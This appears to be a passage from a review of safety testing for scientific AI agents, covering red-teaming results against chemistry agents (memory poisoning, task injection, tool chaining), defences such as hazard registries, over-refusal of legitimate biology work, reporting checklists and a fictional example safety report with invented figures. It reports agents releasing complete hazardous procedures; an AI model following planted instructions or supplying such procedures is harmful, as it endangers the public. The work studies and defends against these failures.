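| Direct request | Asks once, openly | 28.9% |
| Intent hijacking | Redirects the task over several messages | 18.2% |
| Tool chaining | Combines tool calls that look harmless separately | 32.3% |
| Objective drifting | Shifts the agent's goal through misleading tool results | 29.2% |
| Task injection | Plants a competing instruction in a tool result | 21.1% |
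| Memory poisoning | Plants a false note that the agent reads later | 35.4% |

Unlike PAIR in the five-agent study, the five classes of multi-step attack did no better overall than direct requests, succeeding in 24.6% of runs compared with 28.9%. The differences between individual classes are harder to interpret. For example, memory poisoning was possible only in the setting with the most tools, so the extra tools may explain part of its high success rate.

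The choice of attacking model affected attack success rates less than the choice of base model did. Average success rates ranged from 18.4% to 26.5% across the four attacking models and from 9.8% to 35.0% across the four base models under attack.

The 25.6% is the share of runs that an automated judge counted as successes, not the share that produced a working recipe. The agents used simulated tools to search the literature, generate structures, predict properties and assess a synthesis. The judge then checked whether the final answer belonged to the hazard class and ran from a reasonable starting point to the end product. Nobody checked whether the procedure would work or whether the product would be stable, so a fluent but chemically wrong procedure could count as a success. Still, the simulation lets researchers compare attacks under the same conditions without anyone making a dangerous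 substance.

The benchmark also doesn't test the base models without a harness, so it shows how often this agent fails but not how much of the failure the harness adds.

### What the defences left

The team tested six defences, each against the attacks it could detect. Four were general methods, such as repeating the original task to the agent or marking outside text as untrusted. These lowered the attack success rate from about 25% to between 15.0% and 22.5%. The other two were chemistry checks, which lowered it further: screening the compounds the agent was considering cut the rate from 25.6% to 11.0%, and looking them up in a registry of known hazards cut it to 9.2%.

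The registry resembles ChemCrow's list check, and the benchmark suits it well because every target is a known hazard. Even so, the agents released 159 complete procedures, 100 of them from the agent running on DeepSeek. That agent's rate was 23.1% with the registry, compared with 5.6% for the agent running on GPT-5.1. As with SciGuard, the protection depended heavily on the base model.

The defence tests included no harmless tasks, so the cost of each defence to legitimate chemists is unknown.

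### When a low score means the agent can't do the job

The team also tried the attacks on existing agents through their normal interfaces. For each harmful task, they wrote a harmless one of the same form. The table shows how often each agent produced a complete procedure.

| Agent | Harmful tasks | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SKY, which writes recipes for materials | 109 of 240 (45%) | 171 of 240 (71%) |
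| ChemGraph, single agent | 58 of 264 (22%) | 77 of 264 (29%) |
| ChemGraph, several agents | 4 of 264 (2%) | 13 of 264 (5%) |
| ChemToolAgent | 3 of 24 (13%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| CACTUS | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The results on harmless tasks affect how to interpret the results on harmful ones. SKY has the worst score, but it explicitly refused 51 of the harmful tasks and only one of the harmless ones, so it does recognise some hazards. The multi-agent version of ChemGraph looks very safe, but it rarely completes harmless procedures either. ChemToolAgent gave no gradable answer to 13 of the 24 tasks in each set. Of the remaining 11 in each set, it completed all the harmless tasks and 3 of the harmful ones.

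CACTUS answers short chemistry queries and isn't designed to write procedures. It released none of the 24 hazardous procedures, mostly because the tasks were outside its scope. Lee and colleagues asked it for changes to a compound, which can fit in a short answer. With GPT-5.5, their adaptive attack succeeded on 30 of 50 requests. A builder who had tested CACTUS only on complete procedures could easily have mistaken its narrow range for safety.

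## Why has the practice spread unevenly?

An agent often complies with requests that its underlying model would refuse, so people who build scientific agents have good reason to run their own safety tests. Few report doing so, and their safety work differs by field. Chemists screen compounds against lists, medical researchers grade answers for harm, and geoscientists mostly check that the numbers are correct. Nobody appears to have surveyed the builders about their reasons, so any explanation rests largely on indirect evidence, and several could be true at once.

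### Existing safety institutions

Scientists must already satisfy ethics boards, biosafety committees and privacy rules. They may feel that these cover safety, or write up only what their institutions ask for.

The clearest evidence comes from chatbots that offer psychological support to people with cancer. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 reports on 23 projects, nine of which used generative AI.

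| What the report described | Reports (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| Research ethics procedures | 22 |
| Oversight by a person or expert | 15 |
| Privacy or data protection | 13 |
| Control of inaccurate or invented answers | 12 |
| A response to crises or other high-risk situations | 8 |
| Limits on the chatbot's role | 6 |
| Evaluation of safety or adverse events, done or planned | 4 |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | 3 |

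Shen and colleagues suggest that institutions already use ethics and privacy procedures to govern research, while safeguards for open-ended chatbots are newer and less standardised.

The gap between 22 and 8 probably exaggerates the neglect, because a team that interviews patients about an unbuilt chatbot needs ethical approval but not a crisis procedure. Still, at least 13 of the 23 projects had a working system. At most eight projects described a crisis response, so at least five of the working systems had no published crisis response. Those systems may still have had one, and Shen and colleagues do not treat an unreported feature as absent.

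This explanation also fits the form of some safeguards in other fields, where builders turned their field's existing rules into software. ChemCrow's lists come from organisations that control chemical weapons, and CRISPR-GPT's warning links to a moratorium on heritable editing. Biologists can also point to protections outside the agent. Wintermute and colleagues note that DNA suppliers screen orders, biosafety committees oversee laboratories, and turning a design into a weapon is difficult in practice.

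But the institutions leave gaps. Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Biosciences*, note that American and British screening policies apply when someone orders or makes physical DNA, not when an agent designs the sequence. Cloud laboratories often fall outside the DNA industry's own screening framework. Medicine also fits this explanation poorly. If established institutions determined what authors report, medical agent papers would score well on regulation, but Vatsal and colleagues gave most of them the lowest grade for it.

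### Leaving safety to the model's developer

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a chemist could easily assume that the company has taken care of safety. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how AI developers in general often leave security to the language model, giving it only vague instructions, or to users who can't fully judge the risks.

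By contrast, Google developed both Co-Scientist and its base model, so it had no other company to rely on. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* has a full section on safety, and the team ran a large adversarial test. But Google also has far more money and safety staff than a university laboratory, which could explain the difference equally well. And some builders who used another company's model, including the ChemCrow and CRISPR-GPT teams, still added their own checks.

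Relying on a model's own safeguards is riskier with some models than with others. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested 52 models from ten major developers in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The least cautious refused under 10% of dangerous biology queries, and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. Every open-weight model refused less than half. A cautious model isn't enough either, since *BioVeil MATRIX* reports that biology agents helped with dual-use tasks that base models' safeguards block.

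It is also unsettled who should do the testing. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes safety tests for finished applications, which would help the applications' builders take responsibility. But it warns that this could shift the burden away from the companies that make the models, and it presents its tests as a supplement to those companies' own.

### Tests that don't fit the science

Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026), of Argonne National Laboratory, argue in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* that a chemist who looks for a safety test may find the standard ones have little to do with chemistry.

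The practice has spread unevenly partly because general tests don't cover the risks of scientific work. TruthfulQA and FEVER check everyday facts, and BBQ tests for social stereotypes. A model could do well on all of them and still recommend a dangerous laboratory procedure. Some terms also have different meanings in scientific work. In chatbot testing, "toxicity" usually means abusive language, but the scientific dataset UniTox uses it for the harm a drug does to the body. Another scientific benchmark, RoBBR, uses "bias" to mean flaws in a study's methods.

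Chaturvedi and colleagues also argue that the tests cover too few threats. Widely used test sets such as AdvBench focus on generic attacks. The team found almost no science-specific tests for attacks that overload a shared supercomputer, corrupt training data or plant a hidden trigger in a model.

Their remaining complaint is overfitting, which happens when developers tune models to pass well-known tests without making the models safer. This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but the mismatch between the tests' subject and a chemist's work explains much better why a chemist would never run them.

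The argument that builders lack suitable safety tests was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Zhu and colleagues published a benchmark covering six scientific fields in May 2025, and chemistry already had its own test sets. If a lack of tests had been the main obstacle, builders should be using these by now, but most of the known reuse is by safety researchers. Publication delay may explain some of this, since a 2026 paper can describe an agent built much earlier. Attack software also seems to transfer between fields more easily than test questions do. The satellite-data team, for example, used a general-purpose tool.

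According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), safeguards designed for other AI models don't transfer directly to models trained on biological or chemical data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that automated monitoring for misuse is common for language models but exists only in theory for biological tools. A filter that looks for alarming words is of little use when the input is a protein sequence.

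Another complaint is that safety evaluations often treat "chem-bio" as one subject. Chemists and biologists share many laboratory methods, but a pathogen can multiply after its release, whereas the harm from a chemical depends on how much of it someone has made and released. Chemical risk also varies with the starting materials, the reaction, the scale and the route of exposure. Asking a model about a list of named poisons doesn't test whether it can rescue a failed reaction or scale one up, and a team of mostly biologists might not think to test for those skills.

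The *International AI Safety Report* supports part of this complaint, saying that AI risk assessments often focus on pandemics and overlook chemical weapons and toxins. That focus is defensible, since a pandemic could kill far more people. Chemistry also has several safety benchmarks of its own, so the combined label can't explain much of the gap in chemistry testing.

### Who writes the general tests

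Interviews with red-teaming practitioners help explain why the general tests are designed as they are. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search problem. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the skill is in finding many different ones that work. They judged a method by its attack success rate and by how much of the range of possible prompts it covered. The other two saw red teaming as a classification problem, much like detecting hate speech. They decided in advance what counted as harmful and checked answers against those labels.

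Neither approach starts with what could go wrong in a laboratory. A chemist might instead start with a reaction that can explode and work back to the question that would lead someone to it. This is a guess, because there seem to be no comparable interviews with chemists.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues link the search view to training in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and the classification view to training in language processing. The link seems looser in their own figures, since at least 12 of the 14 participants who named language models or language processing as their expertise must have held the search view.

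Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets and often kept the definitions of harm that came with them, so a list written for chatbots can shape many later papers. One participant said that machines can't reliably judge an answer about making poison gas and that a professional has to do it. But none of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, though one had worked with biologists on drug discovery.

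The team interviewed 22 people who had published or studied text-based red-teaming datasets, only three of whom worked in industry. The interviews therefore help explain why general tests neglect scientific harms, but not why scientists use or ignore those tests.

### Careers and journals

A new agent's abilities may help a scientist's career more than its safety tests do, but the evidence for this is thin. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compares more than 27 million papers and finds that those using AI consistently attract more citations. This gives scientists a reason to adopt AI, but the comparison doesn't show whether a safety section would raise or lower a paper's citations.

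Coscientist's developers cut the dual-use study to a single sentence in the main text of the final paper, which fits this explanation. But they could also have cut it to meet a length limit, or because they were wary of publicising misuse.

A journal or conference could require authors to discuss risks. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, has a compulsory question on whether the paper discusses potential risks. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers from 2025 and report that 53% of authors dismissed potential risks. In the main track, about one in six of those who answered "no" left the explanation blank. Authors were much more likely to report following good practice on reproducibility.

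Some of the dismissals may be fair, because a paper on grammar may have no serious risks to discuss. But these authors are AI researchers, so thin discussion of risk isn't limited to chemists and biologists who work on AI. Jinnath and Zhao blame the form for giving authors no incentive to reflect. They also cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist had higher acceptance rates. Reviewers may have rewarded good reporting, or better papers may have had more to report.

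### The cost to useful work

Builders have an obvious reason to leave out safeguards that block legitimate research, as many did in Wintermute and colleagues' tests. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware calls his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "one of frustration". LatchBio and American Wetware helped create those tests and would benefit from fewer refusals, but other people have similar worries. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 130 people from universities, industry, government and policy organisations about AI and biosecurity. The academics wanted safeguards that fit into their work and don't flag plainly legitimate requests, such as an authorised Ebola researcher ordering Ebola strains. DNA suppliers who don't screen orders cited high costs, technical limits and complexity.

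In the best direct example, from geoscience, the satellite-data team found its guardrail too rigid and switched it off for the rest of its tests.

Inconvenience and expense explain missing guardrails much better than missing tests, because guardrails can block people's work and testing an agent doesn't. Tests take time and money, and the most realistic ones are far beyond a small laboratory's budget, but a team can run an existing list of harmful requests for much less money.

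### Communities that rarely meet

The practice may have spread unevenly partly because some chemists have never heard of it. The best evidence would be a count of how often papers on scientific agents cite AI safety research, but nobody seems to have published one, and the available studies measure other divides.

Two studies look at AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field focused on present harms such as social bias. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade 3,536 papers and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other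 field. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on a narrow technical problem may leave out the other field because it isn't relevant.

If two groups who both study harm from AI have so little contact, chemists and AI safety researchers may well have even less. This inference could be wrong, because chemists have no rival theory of AI risk to defend.

Evidence from the sciences is more relevant but doesn't cover safety. *Bridging AI and Science* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a significant gap between AI researchers and scientists, based on the problems and methods in the two groups' papers. For *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied 1,247 papers related to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. They found that using AlphaFold raised collaboration between structural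 biologists and computer scientists by only 0.48%. One reason they give is that the technology became widely accessible, which reduced the need for a specialist partner. The same may be true of agents, since a chemist can build one on a commercial model without working with an AI researcher.

There are also signs of contact between scientists and people who work on AI safety. The geneticist George Church and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety are co-authors of *Generative AI for Biosciences*. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, including people who develop such tools. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, 76% of participants called AI misuse in biology an urgent concern. That figure needs some caution because other percentages in the paper conflict. The paper reports that 47% of interviewees doubted current DNA screening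 tools, but also that 91.8% of the worried 76% did, which would be about 70% of everyone. The sample also included DNA-screening companies and the FBI, so it is weak evidence about the typical agent builder.

Better contact with safety researchers might not be enough. The AI industry employs many of them, yet few of the products in the AI Agent Index had a system card for the agent itself.

### When the risk is low

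Some teams may leave out safeguards because their work doesn't need them. *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (2026) answers "N/A" to a conference checklist's question about safeguards, on the grounds that it releases no data or models of potential concern. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) gives the same answer for three reasons: the system relies on existing tools, the team evaluated its designs only by computer, and any released code would come with a notice that outputs need expert review and biosafety screening before an experiment. The checklist's guidance says that many papers don't require safeguards.

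The fuller answer is weakest in its reliance on existing tools, because combining familiar parts in a harness can make a system more likely to help with harmful requests. A notice also does not stop someone who ignores it.

More broadly, Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that biological attacks are rare for reasons that AI won't necessarily change. Bioweapons are hard to make, and they are also bad weapons because an attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads. Most people who want to cause harm would do better with a bomb, a gun, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. If this is right, a biologist who designs enzymes has less reason to worry about misuse. The same isn't true for chemists, though, and even a very unlikely pandemic could matter more than many likelier attacks.

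In some other cases, low risk is a convincing reason for limited safety work. An agent that averages public rainfall data offers little to an attacker. Shen and colleagues consider usability and acceptability appropriate measures for an early chatbot study. But low risk is a poor excuse for a system that already talks to patients or a chemistry agent whose code anyone can download.

### Telling the explanations apart

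The comparisons in the table could separate these explanations, but a count of papers without safety tests can't, because nearly all of the explanations would lead to the same count.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Reports before and after an ethics board starts asking about crisis procedures | More reports describe a procedure afterwards |
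| Reliance on the model's developer | Agents built on cautious and permissive models | Builders add more checks to the permissive ones |
| Poorly fitting tests | Fields with and without their own test set | Builders' testing rises faster in fields that gain one |
| Careers and journals | Similar journals with and without a compulsory safety test | Authors test mainly where the journal insists |
| Cost to useful work | Guardrails with high and low rates of false alarms | Builders keep the ones with few false alarms |
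| Separate communities | Similar teams with and without an AI safety researcher | Teams that include one test more |
| Low risk | Experts' ratings of each agent's danger, made without seeing its safeguards | The more dangerous agents have more safeguards |

Some of these results would still be ambiguous. For example, a team that already cares about safety is more likely to recruit a safety researcher, so the researcher may not have caused the extra testing.

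Interviews with builders would be an easier place to start. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues based their questions on each participant's published work, so that people would describe what they had done rather than an ideal version of it. An interviewer could likewise go through a paper with the chemist who wrote it and ask why it reports no test for misuse. Some chemists may answer that they ran one and left it out of the paper.

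## How could safety knowledge be shared better?

The easiest proposal to carry out is to require authors to say what they tested. If a chemist tried an agent on dangerous requests but left the result out of the paper, a compulsory question could get them to report it with almost no extra work. Other proposals go much further, such as licensing users or having committees approve experiments. Hardly anyone has tried these ideas on scientific agents, so the best evidence comes from medicine, where journals have used reporting checklists since the 1990s.

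### What agent papers could report

In their 2026 survey of molecular agents, Li and colleagues propose that each agent come with a "governance contract". The contract would record the verified identity of the molecule, the tools the agent may use, the steps that need a person's approval and the conditions for stopping. It would also include a log of inputs, outputs, tool versions and human overrides.

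Li and colleagues propose that papers report, along with the success rate, the number of unsafe or invalid runs, actions that the controls blocked or passed to a person, overspent budgets, recoveries from failure and human interventions. The builders would do this work. Software could log most of the counts automatically, but a chemist would have to decide which runs were unsafe. Li and colleagues have not tested whether reporting these counts helps.

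These counts would reveal accidents better than misuse. An agent that receives no dangerous requests during a study could have no unsafe runs and still help a malicious user later. Researchers would therefore need to report a separate misuse test.

Li and colleagues also sort agents into four levels of autonomy, from assistants and fixed workflows at level 1 to systems that set their own research agenda at level 4, which no agent in their survey has reached. Asking for more safety work at each higher level would be a mistake for misuse, because CACTUS, a level 1 agent, gave many harmful answers under Lee and colleagues' adaptive attack.

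Readers also need enough detail to judge a test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, with a three-page template. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They wrote it for companies' reports on their models, so it would also need to cover the harness, tools and permissions before agent builders could use it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports with the standard. All three came out before the standard did, so the comparison can show what they lacked but not whether the standard improves reporting.

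### Did medical checklists change what authors report?

CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, dates from 1996. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trreports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant.

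One of the five was whether papers said how the staff enrolling patients were kept from knowing which treatment came next. Many trial teams had used this protection but failed to mention it. Papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately. If 30% of papers in other journals did so, about 54% in endorsing journals would.

None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the endorsing journals may simply have attracted more careful authors. Four of the review's five authors also help run CONSORT or work for it. Still, the journals made only a weak effort. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, 63% of leading medical journals endorsed the checklist by 2014, but about half of those did not require authors to follow it.

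A stronger test comes from animal research, which has a similar checklist called ARRIVE. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. Half the authors were asked to complete the checklist, and the other half went through the usual process.

The team then compared 332 accepted papers from the checklist group with 340 from the control group. No paper in either group complied fully. Full compliance was a harsh standard because it required all 38 parts of the checklist, but the results for the separate parts were poor too. Only the reporting of how the animals were kept improved, appearing in 74.1% of papers in the checklist group and 52.1% in the control group.

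This test asked authors to complete a checklist but did not enforce the request. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and authors who ignored two requests still went on to peer review. Hair and colleagues cite better results from ten Nature journals, which made a different checklist compulsory at the first revision. Reporting there improved more than at comparable journals, although this was not a randomised trial. Authors have a strong reason to cooperate at that stage because acceptance is close.

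A form that nobody verifies can also be wrong. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found only three papers with a completed checklist among those it examined, and found contradictions between the checklists and the papers. Some authors had marked information about the animals' health as "not relevant". An unexplained "N/A" about an AI system's safeguards could be wrong in the same way.

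Medicine also has a version of CONSORT for trials of AI systems. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, examined 65 such trials and found that the typical paper satisfied 90% of the checklist. The trial authors said they had used it in only ten papers, and only three of the 52 journals required or recommended it. So most of them reported well without it, perhaps because they knew the older CONSORT checklist.

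For agents, the gaps in reporting matter more than the 90% figure. Only 20% of the papers stated which version of the AI system the trial used, and 42% said whether others could get access to the system or its code. In 23%, the paper gave neither an analysis of the system's errors nor a reason for leaving it out. A safety result for an agent is nearly useless without a version number, because a new base model can change how often the agent complies with harmful requests.

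None of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* published its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline for language models.

The medical evidence favours a short list of questions over a long one, with an editor who checks the answers before accepting the paper. Editors may be tempted to give that checking to a language model. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three models gave the same 20 trials average compliance scores of 80.8%, 64.4% and 54.7%. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, got better results with a narrower task. Their best model, from 2024, agreed with human reviewers on 86.5% of items. But all six models they tested did badly at judging whether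 a paper stated the version and analysed errors, which an editor of agent papers would most need to check. A model could find the relevant passages for a person to judge.

### Licences, committees and the framework of Tang and colleagues

Tang, Jin and colleagues proposed a much broader, three-part framework in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024) and expanded it in a journal version, *Risks of AI scientists* (2025).

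Under human regulation, users would need training and a licence, like drivers, and developers would need certification, like car makers. Committees with expertise in AI safety would review research that uses autonomous agents, much as ethics boards review studies on patients. Outside monitors would normally see only anonymised totals, to protect unpublished research. Only critical incidents would require a detailed external review.

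Agent alignment means training the agent to work safely. Filtering its written answers isn't enough, because actions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Tang and colleagues therefore want agents to learn from step-by-step records of how experts work. These records are scarce because scientists publish their results but not every decision that led to them. An agent would start with restricted, low-risk tasks and get more freedom as it met safety targets.

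Environmental feedback comes from the laboratory and the wider world. An agent might rehearse a procedure in a simulation first, or need experts' approval before it uses a critical tool.

The best argument for combining the three parts is that each can catch a mistake that the others miss. Suppose an agent plans a reaction that will overheat. A trained user might notice the problem in the plan. If the user misses it, a better-trained agent might correct it, and if the agent doesn't, a temperature sensor could trigger a shutdown.

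Governments, universities, expert committees and developers would have to do the work, and there is little evidence that it would help. Tang and colleagues mention initial tests of their red-teaming criteria on chemical synthesis agents but give no results, and say they did not develop or test specific exploits against existing agents. They accept that more checks would slow agents down and that global enforcement would be difficult. The comparison with cars doesn't hold for open-source agents, because anyone can copy the code and run it without a licence.

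Their call for red teaming has held up better. The journal version says that specialised red teaming of AI scientists "is absent", and asks for testers with expertise in both security and the science to use realistic scientific scenarios that progress from small departures from a protocol to dangerous multi-step plans. The claim was already too strong when the article appeared in September 2025, because SafeScientist's developers had attacked their own agent that May. Researchers have attacked several more scientific agents since then, but red teams with scientific expertise and tests of physical safety are still largely missing.

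### Funding conditions and mixed teams

A funder can ask about safety before anyone has built the system. In *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a response to a US government inquiry, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) suggests defining the capabilities that would make a biological or chemical model dangerous. A panel of AI researchers and biosecurity experts would review applications for public money to build such a model and could recommend safeguards or red teaming.

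This would spare low-risk projects the extra review and give applicants a good reason to answer the panel's questions. It would miss many agents, though, because a chemist can connect a commercial model to existing tools without a special grant, and the combination may be more dangerous than its parts. EBRC recognises the problem of combined models and wants tests for it, but it offers no evidence that a review panel would reduce risk.

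Another option is to put the expertise in the research team. In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) suggest appointing an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the integrity of work done with AI. This would help most with silent errors, because someone would have to verify the output. It might do little about misuse after publication, and a junior researcher in the role could find it hard to overrule the head of the laboratory. The essay doesn't report a trial of the proposal.

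Some mixed groups already exist, such as the teams at the Stanford medical workshop. Health system leaders, developers and researchers wrote a guide to health care agents, published by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). *Videos from NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (Turner, 2026) lists talks by the biomedical researcher Russ Altman and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at that workshop.

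A workshop on safeguards mostly attracts people who already care about them. EBRC proposes a better way to reach everyone else, by sending staff from government AI safety institutes to chemistry and biology conferences and adding AI to the safety courses that science students already take. Organisers could measure the effect by checking whether participants' next papers report more tests.

### Shared testing software

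Scientists are more likely to test an agent if they don't have to write the test. EBRC suggests adding chemical and biological tests to Inspect, the UK AI safety institute's software for evaluating models. The institute and a few specialists would do most of the work once, and scientists would then only have to connect their agents and run the tests.

Both the satellite-data team and Lee and colleagues have shown that reusing other people's tests is practical, but neither has shown that easier-to-use software would persuade more chemists to do so.

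EBRC warns that a general test is hard to design for biological and chemical models because their inputs differ so much. Designing one for agents is easier, because most agents accept requests in ordinary language. Scoring the answers is harder to share than the requests. Software can send 200 requests overnight, but someone still has to decide whether the answers would work in a laboratory.

### What to publish and what to restrict

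Scientists normally publish their materials so that others can repeat the work. The materials from a misuse test may include dangerous questions, successful attacks and the answers they produced. EBRC warns that detailed results could show people how to get round a model's safeguards. It recommends controlling access to sensitive methods, test sets and results, and giving developers time to fix a weakness before wide publication. Some weaknesses have no easy fix, especially in models that people have already downloaded.

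Most of a safety test is not dangerous, however. One reasonable division would be:

| Material | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Versions, number of tests, scoring rules and overall results | Public | Readers need them to judge the evidence |
| Testing software and harmless control tasks | Public | Other teams can reuse them and measure over-refusal |
| Harmful requests and successful attacks | Vetted researchers | Attackers could reuse them, and developers could train models to pass |
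| Complete harmful answers | The few experts who grade them | The answer may itself be dangerous |

Restricting access to a test could keep it from some people who build agents and need it. Most of BioSecBench-Refusal, for example, is closed to anyone without special access. Vetting favours people at well-known institutions, so it could easily shut out students, independent researchers and small laboratories in countries with few links to a test's owners.

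Access to a model can be partial. Biologists have already argued over access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Google DeepMind first limited users to ten submissions a day and kept the model private. Many academics objected that this prevented proper peer review. According to EBRC, the company later released code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the model's weights.

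Withholding material may also protect less than it seems to. The developers of Evo, a model that generates genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. EBRC reports that other researchers retrained the published model on such viruses within weeks.

A trusted laboratory could avoid some of this conflict by running restricted tests itself. A builder would submit an agent and get back scores and a general description of its failures, without seeing the questions. EBRC proposes secure facilities of this kind to protect developers' trade secrets, and they could also protect the tests. Someone would have to pay for them, and small teams would need free or cheap access. Until such facilities exist, authors who can't share their tests should make narrower claims, because readers have to take the results on trust.

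### What AI safety researchers could learn from scientists

Scientists in other fields could borrow chemists' lists of known hazards. In *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, a hazard registry stopped more attacks than the general-purpose defences. Geoscientists' validated tools could also reduce silent errors in other kinds of agent.

The attack success rate would be a better measure if it included severity grades like those medical researchers use. Suppose two agents each comply with 10 of 100 harmful requests. One gives ten vague answers that contain nothing beyond what is in a textbook, and the other gives nine vague answers and one complete, workable procedure. Both score 10%, but the second agent is much more dangerous. Clinicians already separate minor harm from severe harm and death when they grade advice, and chemists could define similar grades for their field.

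Incident reviews would also record failures that no tester thought of. The climate researchers' catalogue of their own failures gives other teams specific mistakes to check for. But few people build a career on such reports. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss putting an economic value on negative results and tracking who is accountable for an agent's work in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. A similar system could reward useful incident reports, though their proposal is about organising AI-run science in general.

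AI researchers could also test their own paperwork, as Hair and colleagues did. A large AI conference receives thousands of papers, so its organisers could randomly assign different safety forms to authors and learn within a year which form produced more informative answers.

### An illustration: two minimum safety reports

How much a builder should have to do may depend on how risky the agent is. Li and colleagues say that this risk depends on what the agent is authorized to do, whether its actions can be reversed, which substances and equipment it can affect, and how bad a mistake would be. The risk of misuse also depends on who can use the agent.

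The reports below apply those criteria to two fictional agents. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Rainfall agent | Laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Averages public rainfall records and draws charts | Plans reactions and runs them on a robot |
| Users | Anyone | Trained staff at one university |
| Version | Dated base model, instructions and tools | The same, plus the robot's software |
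| Worst plausible harm | A wrong figure in a flood plan | An injury, or help in making a dangerous compound |
| Errors | 40 questions with known answers: 37 correct, 2 silent errors, 1 crash | 60 plans reviewed by two chemists: 54 sound, 4 unworkable, 2 unsafe |
| Misuse | Not tested: the data are public, and the agent has no other data or tools | 200 harmful requests with adaptive attacks: 8 successes against the base model, 22 against the agent |
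| Severity | Not applicable: no misuse test | Of the agent's 22 harmful answers, chemists graded 19 minor and 3 serious |
| Prompt injection | 20 files with planted instructions: followed 0 | 100 files and tool results: followed 4, none of which reached the robot |
| Legitimate requests refused | 0 of 40 | 18 of 200 |
| Physical trial | Not applicable: no equipment | 50 runs with harmless liquids: 5 blocked actions, 3 human interventions, 1 spill |
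| Material withheld | None | Harmful requests and answers |
| When to retest | After a change of model, instructions, tools or data source | After any change to the model, instructions, tools or robot |
| Responsible person | A named author | A named author and the laboratory's safety officer |
| Effort | About two days | About two months, with outside chemists |

The rainfall report would fit on a page. Its main finding is the two silent errors, which it should describe so that users know what to check. In the injection test, the agent followed none of the 20 planted instructions, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that can only draw charts.

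The laboratory report justifies more caution. Attacks succeeded 4% of the time against the base model and 11% against the agent, so the university shouldn't rely on the model's refusals. One spill in 50 runs is consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 11%, which is too uncertain for unsupervised work with hazardous chemicals. The university could reasonably keep requiring a person to approve every run, and fix the causes of the two unsafe plans before trying anything more dangerous than water.

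The rainfall agent's short report would no longer be enough if its builders let it send flood warnings or search detailed satellite images. An unnoticed error in a warning could send rescuers to the wrong town, and a user could try to track someone with the images. The builders would then have to run the misuse test that they had reasonably skipped.
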